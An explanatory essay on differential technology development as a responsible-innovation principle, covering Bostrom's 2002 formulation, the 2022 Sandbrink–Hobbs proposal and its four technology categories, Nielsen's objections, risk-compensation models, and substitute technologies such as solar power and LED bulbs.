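# Differential technology development as a responsible innovation principle

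## The original idea and the 2022 proposal

Differential technology development is a strategy for reducing the dangers of new technologies by changing the order in which they arrive. Governments, funders or companies that adopt it try to speed up technologies that reduce a risk and delay those that increase it, so that protection exists before the danger does or a safer alternative replaces the dangerous technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in a 2002 paper on existential risks (risks of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects). In 2022, five researchers, four of them at Oxford, restated it as a principle of responsible innovation, the research and policy tradition that tries to steer innovation through anticipation, public involvement, reflection and response.

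The practice may be much older than the name. Anders Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, partly based on the 2022 paper he wrote with four others, gives the example of the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period. The Mohists tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states. They also developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, to make aggressive war impractical.

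### Bostrom's statement of 2002

Bostrom argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development. He limited the claim to a world of many independent powers with little surveillance, and to technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories. Whether an imperfect ban is good enough depends on the technology. For chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, rules that some people break may still be adequate. Bostrom contrasted this with destructive nanobots, microscopic machines that copy themselves in the natural environment, for which a single breach could be fatal to everyone.

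On this argument, people can influence how fast various technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they come into use. Differential technological development, as Bostrom first called it, therefore means trying to slow the implementation of dangerous technologies and speed up that of beneficial ones, especially those that "ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". The final clause matters most for what came later, because it singles out technologies that are valuable for their effect on other technologies. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, reproduces Bostrom's whole passage and comments on it line by line.

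In nanotechnology, Bostrom argued, defensive systems should be in place before offensive capabilities reach many independent powers, because a secret shared by many parties is extremely hard to contain. In biotechnology, he wanted the world to promote vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He counted developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral, unless countries "we identify as responsible" make them, because they then increase those countries' lead over potential enemies. He also listed some technologies that he expected to reduce many risks at once, including surveillance and superintelligence. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, and takes its inclusion as a sign that the definition leaves much room for disagreement.

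Nielsen also finds the opening premise too dismissive of bans. He observes that locks on a house are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar. His example is nuclear power, where public opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed certain kinds of commercially promising technology by making development expensive, without any direct legal prohibition. If that is right, commercial potential depends partly on public sentiment and regulation, and Bostrom was wrong to treat it as a fixed property of the technology.

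The historical record partly supports both positions. Sandberg reviews many attempted bans. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because of lobbying by the dairy industry, and the product survived. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, which largely failed because code is easy to move. By contrast, an international protocol against blinding laser weapons came into force in 1998, before any army had used them in battle, and interest in such weapons appears to have stayed low. Most countries' bans on human reproductive cloning have also held, which Sandberg attributes to very low demand. He concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides on and enforces the ban. They tend to fail when the technology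 is cheap, easy to hide and widely wanted.

None of the bans on Sandberg's list was fully effective. He chose the cases, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate, but they do suggest a weaker premise than Bostrom's, namely that bans rarely stop a technology for good but quite often slow it down. Slowing a technology is already useful to a strategy that depends on timing. Nielsen's objection therefore does little to weaken the case for differential technology development, and he would himself keep bans as one of its tools.

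Bostrom's argument also requires that the order of technologies can change, which the 2002 passage does little to support. Sandberg supplies some of the reasoning. Some sequences are fixed because one technology depends on another. For example, nobody could build a telescope without first making clear glass. But many technologies develop slowly and independently of each other, and some, such as long-distance semaphore systems, are known for a long time before anyone invests in them. In those cases the order is largely an accident. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and suggests that the reverse order would have prevented the massive pandemics in the New World. This makes the large assumption that the sailors would have carried vaccines and shared them. Sandberg's point about order holds even on the pessimistic view that humanity will eventually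 acquire every important capability that technology can provide, since the order still affects how much danger people face along the way.

### The restatement of 2022

The restatement, *Differential technology development* by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), appeared in October 2022 as a preprint, a paper circulated before peer review. Jonas Sandbrink, the lead author, belonged to Oxford's Nuffield Department of Medicine and to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom founded. Hamish Hobbs also worked at the institute. Allan Dafoe listed the Center for the Governance of AI as his affiliation, and Sandberg listed the Oxford Martin School. Jacob Swett was at altLabs, an organisation in Berkeley, California.

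According to the original abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022), responsible innovation has largely concentrated on shaping individual technologies. Climate policy shows why this is too narrow. Governments favour low-emission technologies because they reduce the risk from other technologies. Someone who assessed a solar panel only on its materials, safety and public acceptance would miss the main reason for wanting it, which is that it reduces the burning of coal. *Differential technology development* proposes assessing a technology portfolio instead, meaning a set of technologies judged together, including their effects on one another.

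In its abstract, the 2022 proposal calls for "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". Technologies interact in this sense when one changes the risk that another poses. Suppose that a hazardous technology becomes available in year *h* and its remedy in a later year *r*. Society is then unprotected for *r* − *h* years, an interval that Bostrom, writing about nanotechnology, called a "period of vulnerability". Delaying the hazard or accelerating the remedy shortens the interval, so a funder with no power to stop the hazard can still help. The interval's length depends on the technologies' relative timing, so a discovery that brings both forward by five years makes the interval start sooner without shortening it. This calculation is a simplification, since real technologies seldom arrive on a single date and few remedies work completely.

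The principle is useful in practice only if someone can anticipate or identify a technology's effects and influence its timing. The authors think both are possible in some cases, and that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. They address it to governments that set research priorities and regulate technology, philanthropic funders of research and development, and companies.

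The 2022 proposal covers harmful effects on society in general, with climate change as its model and catastrophic risks from synthetic biology and artificial intelligence as its most promising applications. Bostrom's focus was narrower. His 2002 passage belongs to a paper about existential risk, and his revised definition from 2019, which Nielsen also quotes, explicitly refers to existential risk. The proposal's wider scope includes ordinary cases with a track record, where people can check whether changing the order in which technologies were developed did any good, which is impossible for an extinction risk that has never materialized.

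Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues announced the preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement concerned with doing the most good. They wrote that the idea had already been discussed a fair amount, but only within a limited community, and that to their knowledge no academic article had yet set it out comprehensively. They wanted to explore it thoroughly, find out where it could work in practice, and make it accessible to researchers and policymakers more widely. They credited the concept to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, although the term and the definition date from his 2002 paper.

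### The choice of name

The same announcement records a discussion about what to call the principle. The leading alternatives were "responsible innovation sequencing" and "differential progress". The authors kept the existing term because they thought it would best place the article within the literature on responsible innovation.

This explanation accounts well enough for the rejection of "differential progress", which could cover advances in ethics or institutions as easily as advances in technology. It accounts less well for the rejection of "responsible innovation sequencing", since that term describes the strategy plainly and includes the name of the literature the proposal was meant to join. The existing term's following may have influenced the choice, though the announcement does not give that as a reason.

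The authors saw merit in a wider scope. They mention defining technology broadly, to include "not only gadgets but also methods, techniques and institution design ...", or extending the concept to things other than technology. Under the broad definition, but not the narrow one, a better procedure for reviewing dangerous experiments could count as a risk-reducing technology, and a funder could support it under the same principle as a vaccine. The authors renamed the proposal risk-sensitive innovation when they published it in a journal in 2024.

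### Why the proposal grew out of biosecurity

Sandbrink came to the subject from medicine. A biography from the European Leadership Network, a security policy think tank, lists a degree in medical sciences at Oxford and early research on infectious disease and on platform vaccines, which developers can adapt to many different pathogens. His later doctoral thesis, *Panoptic dual-use management* (Sandbrink, 2023), examined how advances in synthetic biology and AI could help someone deliberately release a pandemic pathogen. Its case studies included the engineering of viruses for vaccines and gene therapy. Such research is "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge can be used to heal or to harm.

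In August 2022, two months before the preprint appeared, Sandbrink described the idea in the Hear This Idea interview *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research*. He considered it particularly important for biosecurity, where the question is whether the world can delay developing the ability to create pandemics until it can robustly contain them. His fellow guest Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab, summarized the same idea as "Delay, detect, defend".

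Hazards are easy to pair with remedies in biology, partly because the remedies are easy to identify. Anyone worried about an engineered pandemic can point to vaccines, protective equipment and pathogen detection systems, and can ask how far along each of them is. Many of these remedies also work whatever the source of the outbreak. In the interview, Sandbrink argued for giving most weight to measures that help against natural, accidental and deliberate pandemics alike, and his first example was good detection. Delay has limited value by itself. Esvelt expects that attempts to stop the spread of dangerous capabilities will eventually fail, the same doubt Bostrom raised about bans, so the point of delay is to gain time to build detection and defence.

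Neither guest proposed replacing direct control with reordering. Sandbrink divided "delay" into three efforts: stopping the riskiest research, restricting access to sensitive genetic data and materials, and shifting the whole biotechnology portfolio towards less risky work. He connected differential technology development with the third.

In his thesis, Sandbrink similarly argues that oversight of individual research projects deals effectively with high-risk research but misses the risk that builds up across a broad and diffuse body of work. His solution draws on methods for cutting carbon emissions. Funders and others would treat the risk of misuse as a negative externality, a harm to people outside the project, and create incentives to avoid it. For instance, a funder choosing between two borderline projects could pick the one with the lower risk of misuse, and researchers would learn to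 propose safer work. The thesis came a year after the preprint, so it cannot be the preprint's source, but the two share a criticism of project-by-project oversight and a model in climate policy. Biosecurity Fundamentals, a course on pandemics, has since assigned the paper by Sandbrink and colleagues and asked students to apply its framing to AI and biotechnology.

However, biology may be an unusually favourable starting point. A vaccine has one main purpose and acts directly on the problem. Sandberg warns that the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and often mix good with bad.

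### The four categories

Applying the principle requires identifying which technologies raise a risk and which reduce it. The 2022 proposal offers four categories for doing this. The definitions below paraphrase the authors' announcement, and the examples come from Sandberg's chapter.

| Category | Definition | Ordinary example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing technology | Harms society gradually, or could cause a catastrophe | A power plant that burns fossil fuel |
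| Safety technology | Reduces the harm of a risk-increasing technology by modifying it | Equipment that captures the plant's carbon emissions |
| Defensive technology | Reduces the risk from another technology without modifying that technology | Seat belts and airbags in cars |
| Substitute technology | Gives similar benefits to a risk-increasing technology at less risk | Clean energy in place of fossil fuel |

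The first category is broad enough to include both a smokestack that does slow damage and an engineered pathogen that might never escape. Assessing the smokestack requires measurements, while assessing the pathogen requires estimates of something that has not happened. The remaining categories describe relationships between technologies. Carbon capture equipment, for example, is a safety technology only in relation to a specific power plant.

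For the same reason, the classification depends heavily on where one draws the boundary of the risky technology. Sandberg classes seat belts and airbags as defensive because they add features to a car without changing its basic technology. But manufacturers build them into the vehicle, so a car with airbags could equally be considered a modified car, which would make the airbag a safety technology.

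## Safety technologies and defensive technologies

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish safety technologies from defensive technologies by whether the protection modifies the risky technology. A filter in a factory chimney is a safety technology because it changes the factory, while an air purifier in a house downwind is a defensive technology because it leaves the factory unchanged. This test makes the airbag hard to classify.

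Whether something is a safety technology or a defensive technology depends on which risky technology is being considered. Sandberg describes the race to develop encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which he expects to break nearly all current encryption once they mature. Relative to quantum computers, the new encryption is a defensive technology because it protects against them without modifying them. Relative to a bank's payment system, it is a safety technology because installing it modifies the system, which would otherwise become unsafe.

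Whether something counts as a safety technology also depends on the risk being considered. Carbon capture reduces a coal plant's contribution to climate change, but it is not a safety technology relative to coal mining accidents. It may slightly increase those accidents, since the capture equipment uses energy and the plant has to burn more coal for the same output.

### Where the risky technology ends

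Sandberg classes permissive action links, like carbon capture, as safety technologies. These code locks, in use since the 1960s, prevent anyone without the code from launching or detonating a nuclear warhead. He counts crumple zones and safety glass, like seat belts and airbags, as defensive technologies because they leave the basic technology of the car unchanged.

By that reasoning, carbon capture and code locks on warheads should be defensive too. Capture equipment can be fitted to the end of a power plant's flue while the plant burns coal as before, and a lock doesn't change the physics of the bomb. Crumple zones pose the opposite problem. Engineers design these sections of the car's body to collapse in a crash, so it is odd to describe them as something added to the car.

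The definitions do not specify whether "modify" means changing the principle on which a technology works or changing the product that people build and operate. Under the first reading, all these devices are defensive technologies because they leave the original technology unmodified. Under the second, they are all safety technologies. Neither reading produces Sandberg's list.

Treating the whole product as the technology seems better, since whoever controls the product decides what goes into it. A seat belt is then a safety technology relative to the wearer's own car. Sandberg's label is still right in one important case. When a drunk driver hits someone, the risky technology is the drunk driver's car, which the victim's seat belt does not modify. A seat belt is therefore defensive relative to other people's cars, although it is neither a safety technology nor a defensive one for a pedestrian.

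Some technologies are hard to classify even on this reading. Sandberg also lists tools for monitoring compliance, such as trustworthy verification methods, among the safety technologies. But a satellite that photographs missile silos does not modify the missiles, so by his definition it should be defensive. A fence that keeps workers away from an industrial robot is also defensive, because it does not modify the robot, but it protects nobody unless the factory's owner builds it.

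### Who has to adopt the protection

The distinction is useful mainly because it indicates who has to cooperate. A safety technology works only where the people who develop or use the risky technology adopt it, while a defensive technology can also protect against people who refuse. This is only a rule of thumb, since a few defensive technologies, such as the fence around the robot, also need the owner's consent. For practical purposes, whether a technology needs consent matters more than the exact meaning of "modify".

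Formally adopting a safety technology may not be enough. According to Sandberg, the American military resented the code locks and for many years lagged far behind in implementing them, even though they were mandatory. Officers may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros. If so, the locks gave the warheads almost no protection. Sandberg connects this with a maxim of security engineering, that security should be "built in, not bolt-on". Later design choices depend on earlier ones, so a safety technology that arrives late often has little effect. He calls this a small-scale form of differential technology development, and thinks it applies even more strongly to how an organisation builds security into its routines.

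This distinction also affects timing, which the definitions do not cover. A safety technology usually has to be ready while the risky technology is still being developed, or at least before its users have formed habits. A defensive technology can come later and still help if it is ready before the harm occurs.

Whether people adopt a safety technology willingly depends largely on who suffers without it. Nielsen gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the first year, the aircraft never recovered commercially, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer jets. He calls this a "safety loop". It works well when the consumer bears an obvious and immediate risk, but badly when the harm is slow, hard to measure, spread over many people, or borne by third parties. It works badly for carbon capture, for example, because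 the plant's operator pays for the equipment while the benefit goes to everyone.

A hypothetical example shows how much adoption can matter. Suppose a technology causes an expected 100 units of harm a year, 40 from careful users who keep the safeguards and 60 from users who remove them. A safety technology that prevents 90% of the harm from careful users, but none of the rest, prevents 36 units. A defence that halves the harm from all users prevents 50.

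| Protection | Harm from careful users | Harm from users who strip safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Safety technology | 4 | 60 | 64 |
| Defence | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Both | 2 | 30 | 32 |

The safety technology is far more effective where people use it, but it leaves more harm overall than the mediocre defence. Even a perfect safety technology would leave 60 of the original 100 units of harm. More generally, let *c* be the share of the harm that comes from careful users, *a* the fraction of that share that the safety technology removes, and *d* the fraction of all harm that the defence removes. With both in place, the remaining harm is 100 × (1 − *ac*) × (1 − *d*). The safety technology alone removes more harm than the defence alone only if *ac* is greater than *d*. With the figures above, careful users would have to cause more than about 56% of the harm.

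The two protections also overlap. The safety technology removes 36 units by itself, but only 18 once the defence is in place. A funder who has already paid for a good defence therefore has less reason to pay for the safety technology, and vice versa.

The division between the two groups of users is less fixed than the example suggests. Hoy and colleagues (2023) study vehicle safety devices among drivers who differ in how burdensome they find taking care, or in how much they would lose in an accident. They ask, among other things, which drivers value a device enough to buy it. If the buyers are mostly drivers who were already careful, then *c* is small among them, and a device that performs very well in tests may prevent few accidents.

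Defensive technologies also need adopters, though different ones, such as people who will buy an air purifier and switch it on. The forum post *Thinking Out Loud*, a reader's response to the 2022 proposal, argues that distributing a defensive technology matters as well as inventing it. If everyone is equally exposed, a defence that halves losses for the half of the population that can afford it reduces total losses by only a quarter. In the invented example, this would leave losses of 75, more than with the safety technology.

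### Nielsen's objection

Differential technology development assumes that people can agree on which technologies reduce a risk, but Nielsen doubts that they can. People often summarize the principle as a preference for defensive over offensive technologies, and he objects that one person's offensive technology is another's defensive technology.

His clearest example is the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States in the 1980s, nicknamed "Star Wars". The shield looks purely defensive because it would destroy missiles in flight, but many analysts thought it would undermine mutually assured destruction, in which neither side dares to attack because the other would retaliate. A country behind a working shield has less to fear from retaliation, so it may be more willing to strike first. The Soviet Union might have acted hastily in anticipation of this.

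Forces designed to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate can devastate a country, but their purpose is to deter anyone from using nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks the balance depends on details such as the owner's military doctrine and how easily it could use the same forces for a first strike.

Nielsen also discusses brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a computer. Some people have told him that these are obviously protective, because they could amplify human thinking and put people on a more equal footing with future superhuman AI. But they could also let companies or governments influence or even dominate individuals. Nielsen reports that when he goes through such cases, people often deny any ambiguity. Well-informed people say that the interface is obviously defensive, and others say that it is obviously offensive.

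This is a serious problem for a principle meant to guide funding. Nielsen worries that money spent in its name could create more problems than it solves. He accepts that existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering, are often easy to judge. The long-run effects of new technologies are the hardest to judge, and these are what the principle is supposed to help with.

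### Naming one specific risk

One could reply that Nielsen's standard for these labels is too demanding, because we only need to decide whether a technology reduces a particular risk from a particular technology, not whether it is defensive in general.

The later versions of the proposal move in this direction. The 2022 abstract of *Differential technology development* refers broadly to risk-reducing interactions between technologies. The abstract of its December 2023 revision instead refers to reducing "a specific risk across a technology portfolio", and the abstract of the journal article by Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), *Risk-sensitive innovation*, uses the same phrase in the plural. The change addresses part of what Nielsen says, though it was not a response to him, since the revision appeared about a month before he published his notes.

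Labeling a technology relative to a specific risk works fairly well for brain-computer interfaces, because the people who disagree about them are mostly thinking of different risks. An interface could be defensive relative to the risk that AI outmatches human beings, but it is risk-increasing relative to the risk that governments control their citizens' minds. Both labels can be correct at once. Naming the technology more narrowly also helps because, as Nielsen points out, much depends on choices made during development, such as who owns the interface, how centralized it is and how secure it is. A secure device under its user's control and one that a government can access remotely probably deserve separate labels.

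The reply fails for the missile shield because both sides of that argument are concerned with the same risk, nuclear war, and disagree about whether the shield raises or lowers it. Defining the risk more narrowly, as the damage from a missile already in flight, would settle how to label the shield, since everyone would agree that it reduces that damage. But this definition leaves out the disputed effect on the risk of war, which a government needs to know about when deciding whether to build a shield.

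Reducing one risk can also increase others. *The low‐carbon risk society*, a study of energy policy, classifies these side effects as risk offset, risk transfer, risk substitution or risk transformation. In the usual sense of these terms, an offset is more of the same kind of risk for the same people, and a transfer is the same kind of risk for other people. Substitution creates a different kind of risk for the same people, and transformation creates a different kind of risk for other people. For each of solar energy, electric vehicles and energy-efficiency retrofits, the study describes twelve trade-offs that cover all four types.

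Counting a single risk across the whole population accounts for offsets and transfers of that risk, but it misses other kinds of harm. For example, *Thinking Out Loud* observes that large sport-utility vehicles shift danger onto people in smaller cars. A count of all road deaths, not only those of the vehicle's occupants, includes this effect. The same post mentions flood barriers that increase erosion on neighbouring land, which even a careful assessment of flooding alone would leave out.

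The proposal seems to allow for this limit. Its 2023 abstract describes the approach as "one lens" for generating options, which can then receive "more holistic consideration". On that view, the labels produce a list of candidates, and someone still has to judge each candidate's overall effect. Nielsen recommends regularly re-evaluating whether a given line of work reduces risk, getting independent assessments from diverse sources, and doing more historical study of technologies whose consequences surprised people. He also wonders whether prediction markets could help.

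### When protection encourages risk

Critics consider the missile shield dangerous because protection changes what a country is willing to do. Economists call this risk compensation, in which people take more risk because a safeguard has made an activity safer. In a 1975 paper, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

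Risk compensation probably falls far short of cancelling out the benefits of safety technologies on today's roads. The European Commission's *eSafety* (2021) reports that secondary safety technologies, which protect people once a crash happens, continue to deliver large savings. It is less confident about new devices inside vehicles, which could increase or decrease the risk of injury. A fall in casualties does not rule out some risk compensation, since it shows only that the safeguard outweighed any change in behaviour.

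In the invented example above, the safety technology cuts the harm from each careful use to a tenth, so careful users would have to increase their use tenfold to cancel the benefit. The defence only halves the harm, so a doubling of all use would cancel it. Increased use can therefore cancel the benefit of a weak safeguard much more easily than that of a strong one. Users may also respond by switching to a more dangerous version of the technology, which can cancel the benefit even if use does not increase.

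This second response is central to the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft. Dafoe also co-wrote the 2022 proposal. In the model, two rival states race to deploy a new military technology. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every round. Each state then chooses whether to wait or deploy, and if it deploys, how capable a version to use. More capable versions are more likely to win the race. But a state that deploys the most capable version its knowledge allows ("full implementation") runs a higher risk of causing a disaster than one that deploys a version a step below. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

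The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −*e*, where *e* lies between 0 and 1 and measures the enmity between the two. A disaster gives each a payoff of −1, so both would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

Making full implementation safer reduces the chance of disaster each time a state uses its most capable version, but it also makes states more willing to use that version. One state's greater willingness also puts pressure on the other. Stafford and colleagues illustrate this with a race in which one state is a level ahead and enmity is fairly low, at 0.3. If the risk of full implementation is below about 17%, both states always deploy the most capable version they can. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind prefers to wait. Above about 20%, both wait, and if the state that is behind catches up, they deploy only the more cautious version.

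Suppose safety research reduces the risk of full implementation from 25% to 15%, and the other settings of that illustration stay the same. At 25%, the leader in the model masters the technology without incident in about 57% of races. The laggard catches up in the other 43%, and about 9% of those races end in disaster, so the overall chance of disaster is roughly 4%. At 15%, both states deploy their most capable version at once, and the overall chance of disaster rises to roughly 16%, about four times as high, even though the technology is much safer to use.

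These figures depend on the settings, and the general result is conditional. Stafford and colleagues prove it for equally matched rivals, provided that the less capable version performs moderately well and is fairly safe when a state uses it cautiously. Their calculations suggest that it also holds across a wide range of settings when one state is ahead. It still holds when they add more competitors or assume that a disaster harms only the state that caused it. They assume throughout that the rivals settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour that the incentives allow, so a real race could be more dangerous.

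The model does not imply that safety research is usually harmful. If both states already use their most capable versions, making those versions safer cannot encourage a move to more capable ones, so it only reduces the risk. According to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. Bitter enemies are more likely than mild rivals to be deploying them already, so a safety improvement is more likely to help in their case. In the model, reducing enmity never increases the risk of disaster, which makes it a more dependable measure than any improvement in the technology.

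Stafford and colleagues offer researchers two pieces of advice. Sometimes it may be better to hold back safety findings until they can reduce the danger substantially, because a partial improvement may be just enough to persuade a state to deploy. In other cases, researchers might do more good by making a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it over the more dangerous one. This safer version is close to the 2022 proposal's idea of a substitute technology.

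The model also suggests a less dismissive explanation for the row of zeros. Stafford and colleagues treat the use of code locks as a trade-off between military capability and safety. A lock that stops an unauthorised launch could also delay an authorised one, so an officer who feared delay more than an accident had a reason to bypass it. A safety technology with less effect on performance might have met less resistance.

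Defensive technologies can also lead to risk compensation, though the model does not cover them. *Thinking Out Loud* suggests that a country with good defences may develop risky technologies more aggressively because it is less exposed to the consequences. That country then gets most of the benefit of its defences, while the extra danger falls on everyone else too.

### Other ways to sort protective technologies

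Some writers don't distinguish protective technologies by whether they modify the risky technology. In *The rise of risk-mitigating technologies*, the economist Alberto Galasso uses one broad category for technologies that make bad outcomes less likely. This is probably enough for his purpose of advising firms on what customers will want after a pandemic. It would be less useful to a funder in the invented example, who needs to know that only one of the two protections works against users who remove safeguards.

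Supporters of defensive acceleration (def/acc), a movement to speed up protective technologies, classify technologies by whether they favour attackers or defenders. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange advises choosing the most strategically important areas, identifying technologies there that probably favour defence over offence, and developing some of these sooner, faster or further than the others. This approach avoids the puzzle about airbags, but Nielsen's objection applies to it in full, because it requires judging which side a technology favours.

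The post *Beyond Defensive Technology* offers a more developed alternative, defining defensive technologies as those that preserve the status quo. It divides them into three groups. Securing technologies ensure that a planned course of action happens. Assuring technologies help people predict what will happen in areas they do not control. Insuring technologies help people return to normal after something has gone wrong. The definition covers accidents as well as attacks, so a sprinkler system counts as defensive.

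This scheme classifies an airbag the same way whether or not it counts as part of the car, because either way it helps keep a passenger in their present state of health. Monitoring tools, which were awkward for Sandberg to classify, fit easily among the assuring technologies. However, the scheme does not distinguish technologies by who must adopt them. A code lock and a bunker both preserve the status quo, but only the lock requires the cooperation of whoever holds the weapon.

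The post also discusses who benefits from protection more openly than the 2022 proposal does. Preserving the status quo is good only if the status quo is good. Encryption that protects dangerous biological information from theft can also hide images of child abuse, and defensive technologies can make a dictator harder to overthrow. Under the 2022 proposal, a technology counts as a safety or defensive technology if it reduces a risk to society, so one that mainly protected a dictator would not obviously qualify. But someone still has to decide what counts as a harm to society, and dictators and their subjects may disagree about that.

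The post proposes countering risk compensation by building limits on use into the technology itself. Its hypothetical example is advanced weapons that would switch themselves off if a country used them to start an unjust conflict. In the terms of the 2022 proposal, this would be a safety technology, and an extreme case of one that depends on adoption. According to the post, organisations would be very unlikely to accept equipment that might become useless in certain situations.

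## Substitute technologies

A substitute technology lowers risk by reducing demand for a risky technology, without requiring a ban or protection against the harm. People seldom need much persuading to give up a dangerous technology when a safer one serves them equally well. Sandberg describes a similar effect on file sharing. Prosecutions around the world, supported by the entertainment industry, failed to eliminate it, but innovation in file sharing seems to have slowed in recent years because convenient and fairly cheap streaming services compete with it.

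Unlike a safety technology, a substitute can spread without the consent of the risky technology's maker, because customers can switch to it. The owner of a coal plant cannot stop a household from putting solar panels on its roof, although the owner can lobby for rules that make panels more expensive.

### Similar benefits, less risk and displacement

Sandbrink and colleagues define a substitute as a technology that offers similar benefits to another with less risk. Their definition leaves out displacement, the condition that people use less of the riskier technology as a result. Without displacement, the substitute only adds its own risk, however small, to the existing risk.

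A substitute may match the benefits of the technology it is meant to replace for some uses but not others. Solar panels without batteries can replace a coal plant at noon but not at midnight, so the plant may stay open to supply power at night. Substitution also fails when the user wants to cause harm. A safer way to deliver vaccines, one of Sandberg's examples, may appeal to vaccine developers, but it is no use to someone looking for a weapon. Society still needs defences or controls on access to deal with people who intend harm.

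A substitute can also turn out to be as dangerous as the original. Bisphenol S, a supposedly less toxic replacement for the bisphenol A in food and drink cans, proved to mimic oestrogen just as strongly and be just as toxic to embryos. Chemists call this a "regrettable substitution". Biggi, Giuliani and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Directed Technical Change*, looked for the same pattern after the Stockholm Convention, a treaty that in 2004 banned or strictly limited 12 highly toxic and long-lasting pollutants, including the pesticide DDT. They collected over 90,000 patents from 1965 to 2014 on chemicals that resemble the banned ones in structure and function, and used software to predict how toxic their compounds were. They counted a patent as regrettable if it avoided all 12 pollutants but contained chemicals that were similarly toxic and persistent.

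After 2004, regrettable patents increased relative to a comparison group of safer ones, by about 150% of their earlier yearly average worldwide and about 135% in the United States. This suggests that a ban alone is an unreliable way to get safer substitutes. The treaty listed particular substances, so a company could comply by switching to a closely related chemical. The increase does not show that the treaty made the world more toxic, since companies never sell many of the chemicals they patent, and the ban may have prevented more harm than the replacements caused.

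The chemicals also show how the goals of similar benefits and less risk can conflict. A pesticide that stays in the soil for years protects crops for longer, but its persistence also lets it build up in animals and people. The more closely a replacement matches what users valued in the original, the more likely it is to share the property that caused the harm.

Even an excellent substitute can fail to displace an existing technology. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that cutting emissions requires using less coal and oil as well as more wind, solar and nuclear power. When demand for electricity is growing, solar power can expand for years without any coal plants closing. It still helps if it prevents the construction of new coal plants, but nobody can observe that effect directly.

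The safer a substitute is, the less of the risky technology it has to displace to reduce total risk. Let *r* be the risk from one unit of the risky technology, *s* the risk from one unit of the substitute, and *d* the number of units of the risky technology that each unit of the substitute displaces. Each unit of the substitute changes total risk by *s* − *dr*, so total risk falls only if *d* is greater than *s*/*r*. A substitute with half the risk of the original has to displace more than half a unit for every unit used. One with a twentieth of the risk needs to displace only slightly more than a twentieth of a unit, so it reduces total risk even if nine-tenths of its output meets new demand.

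### Low-emission energy

The leading example in all three versions of the proposal is low-emission energy. Sandbrink and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2024 article that this example shows that managing the timing of technologies can reduce harm to society. Solar power is the best-documented case. Sandberg writes that its developers explicitly intended it as a substitute for fossil fuels, at first perhaps mostly because those would run out, and later because of pollution and climate change.

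For a long time solar power was far too expensive to compete. Sandberg cites Swanson's law, by which the price of solar modules falls by about 20%, called the learning rate, each time the total number ever shipped doubles. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026), a report on the solar industry's annual technology roadmap, gives a higher learning rate of 26% for 1976 to 2025, up from 24.9% two editions earlier. After ten doublings, a 20% rate leaves the price at about 11% of its starting level, and a 26% rate leaves it at about 5%.

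Some of the recent fall in price probably has little to do with learning. Module prices dropped by 33% in 2024, to $0.08 per watt. TaiyangNews's *Solar PV Industry Sets 703 GW Shipment Record in 2024* attributes this partly to overcapacity. By the end of 2025 the price had recovered slightly, to about $0.09. Selling at a loss lowers the price without lowering production costs, and manufacturers cannot do it indefinitely.

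A subsidy raises sales while a technology is still too expensive for most buyers. Higher sales give manufacturers experience and justify bigger factories, which lowers the cost, and the lower price attracts more buyers, who need a smaller subsidy or none. Suppose a module costs twice what buyers will pay without help. At a learning rate of 20%, cumulative sales have to reach about 8.6 times their starting level before the price has halved and the subsidy can end, compared with about 4.9 times at a rate of 26%. If the government covers the gap on every module until then, it spends roughly 40% less in total at the higher rate.

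LED bulbs in India followed a similar course. EEIST's *New Economics of Innovation* (2021) reports that under the country's efficient lighting policy, annual sales rose from 3 million in 2012 to 670 million in 2018, while prices fell by 85%. LEDs went from being the most expensive bulbs to the cheapest. At that point, even buyers who don't care about emissions will choose the substitute.

Extra sales may cause only part of the fall in price that a learning curve shows. Sandberg lists many possible causes, including a more practised workforce, standardization, redesign and efficiency gains that spill over from similar products. He also mentions survivorship bias: people study the technologies that succeeded, so typical learning rates may be higher than a funder should expect from a new technology. If much of the improvement comes from research or progress in other industries, subsidizing sales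 lowers the price less than the curve implies. In their survey *The Economics of Climate Innovation*, Dugoua and Moscona (2025) stress the need to match the policy instrument to the maturity of the technology.

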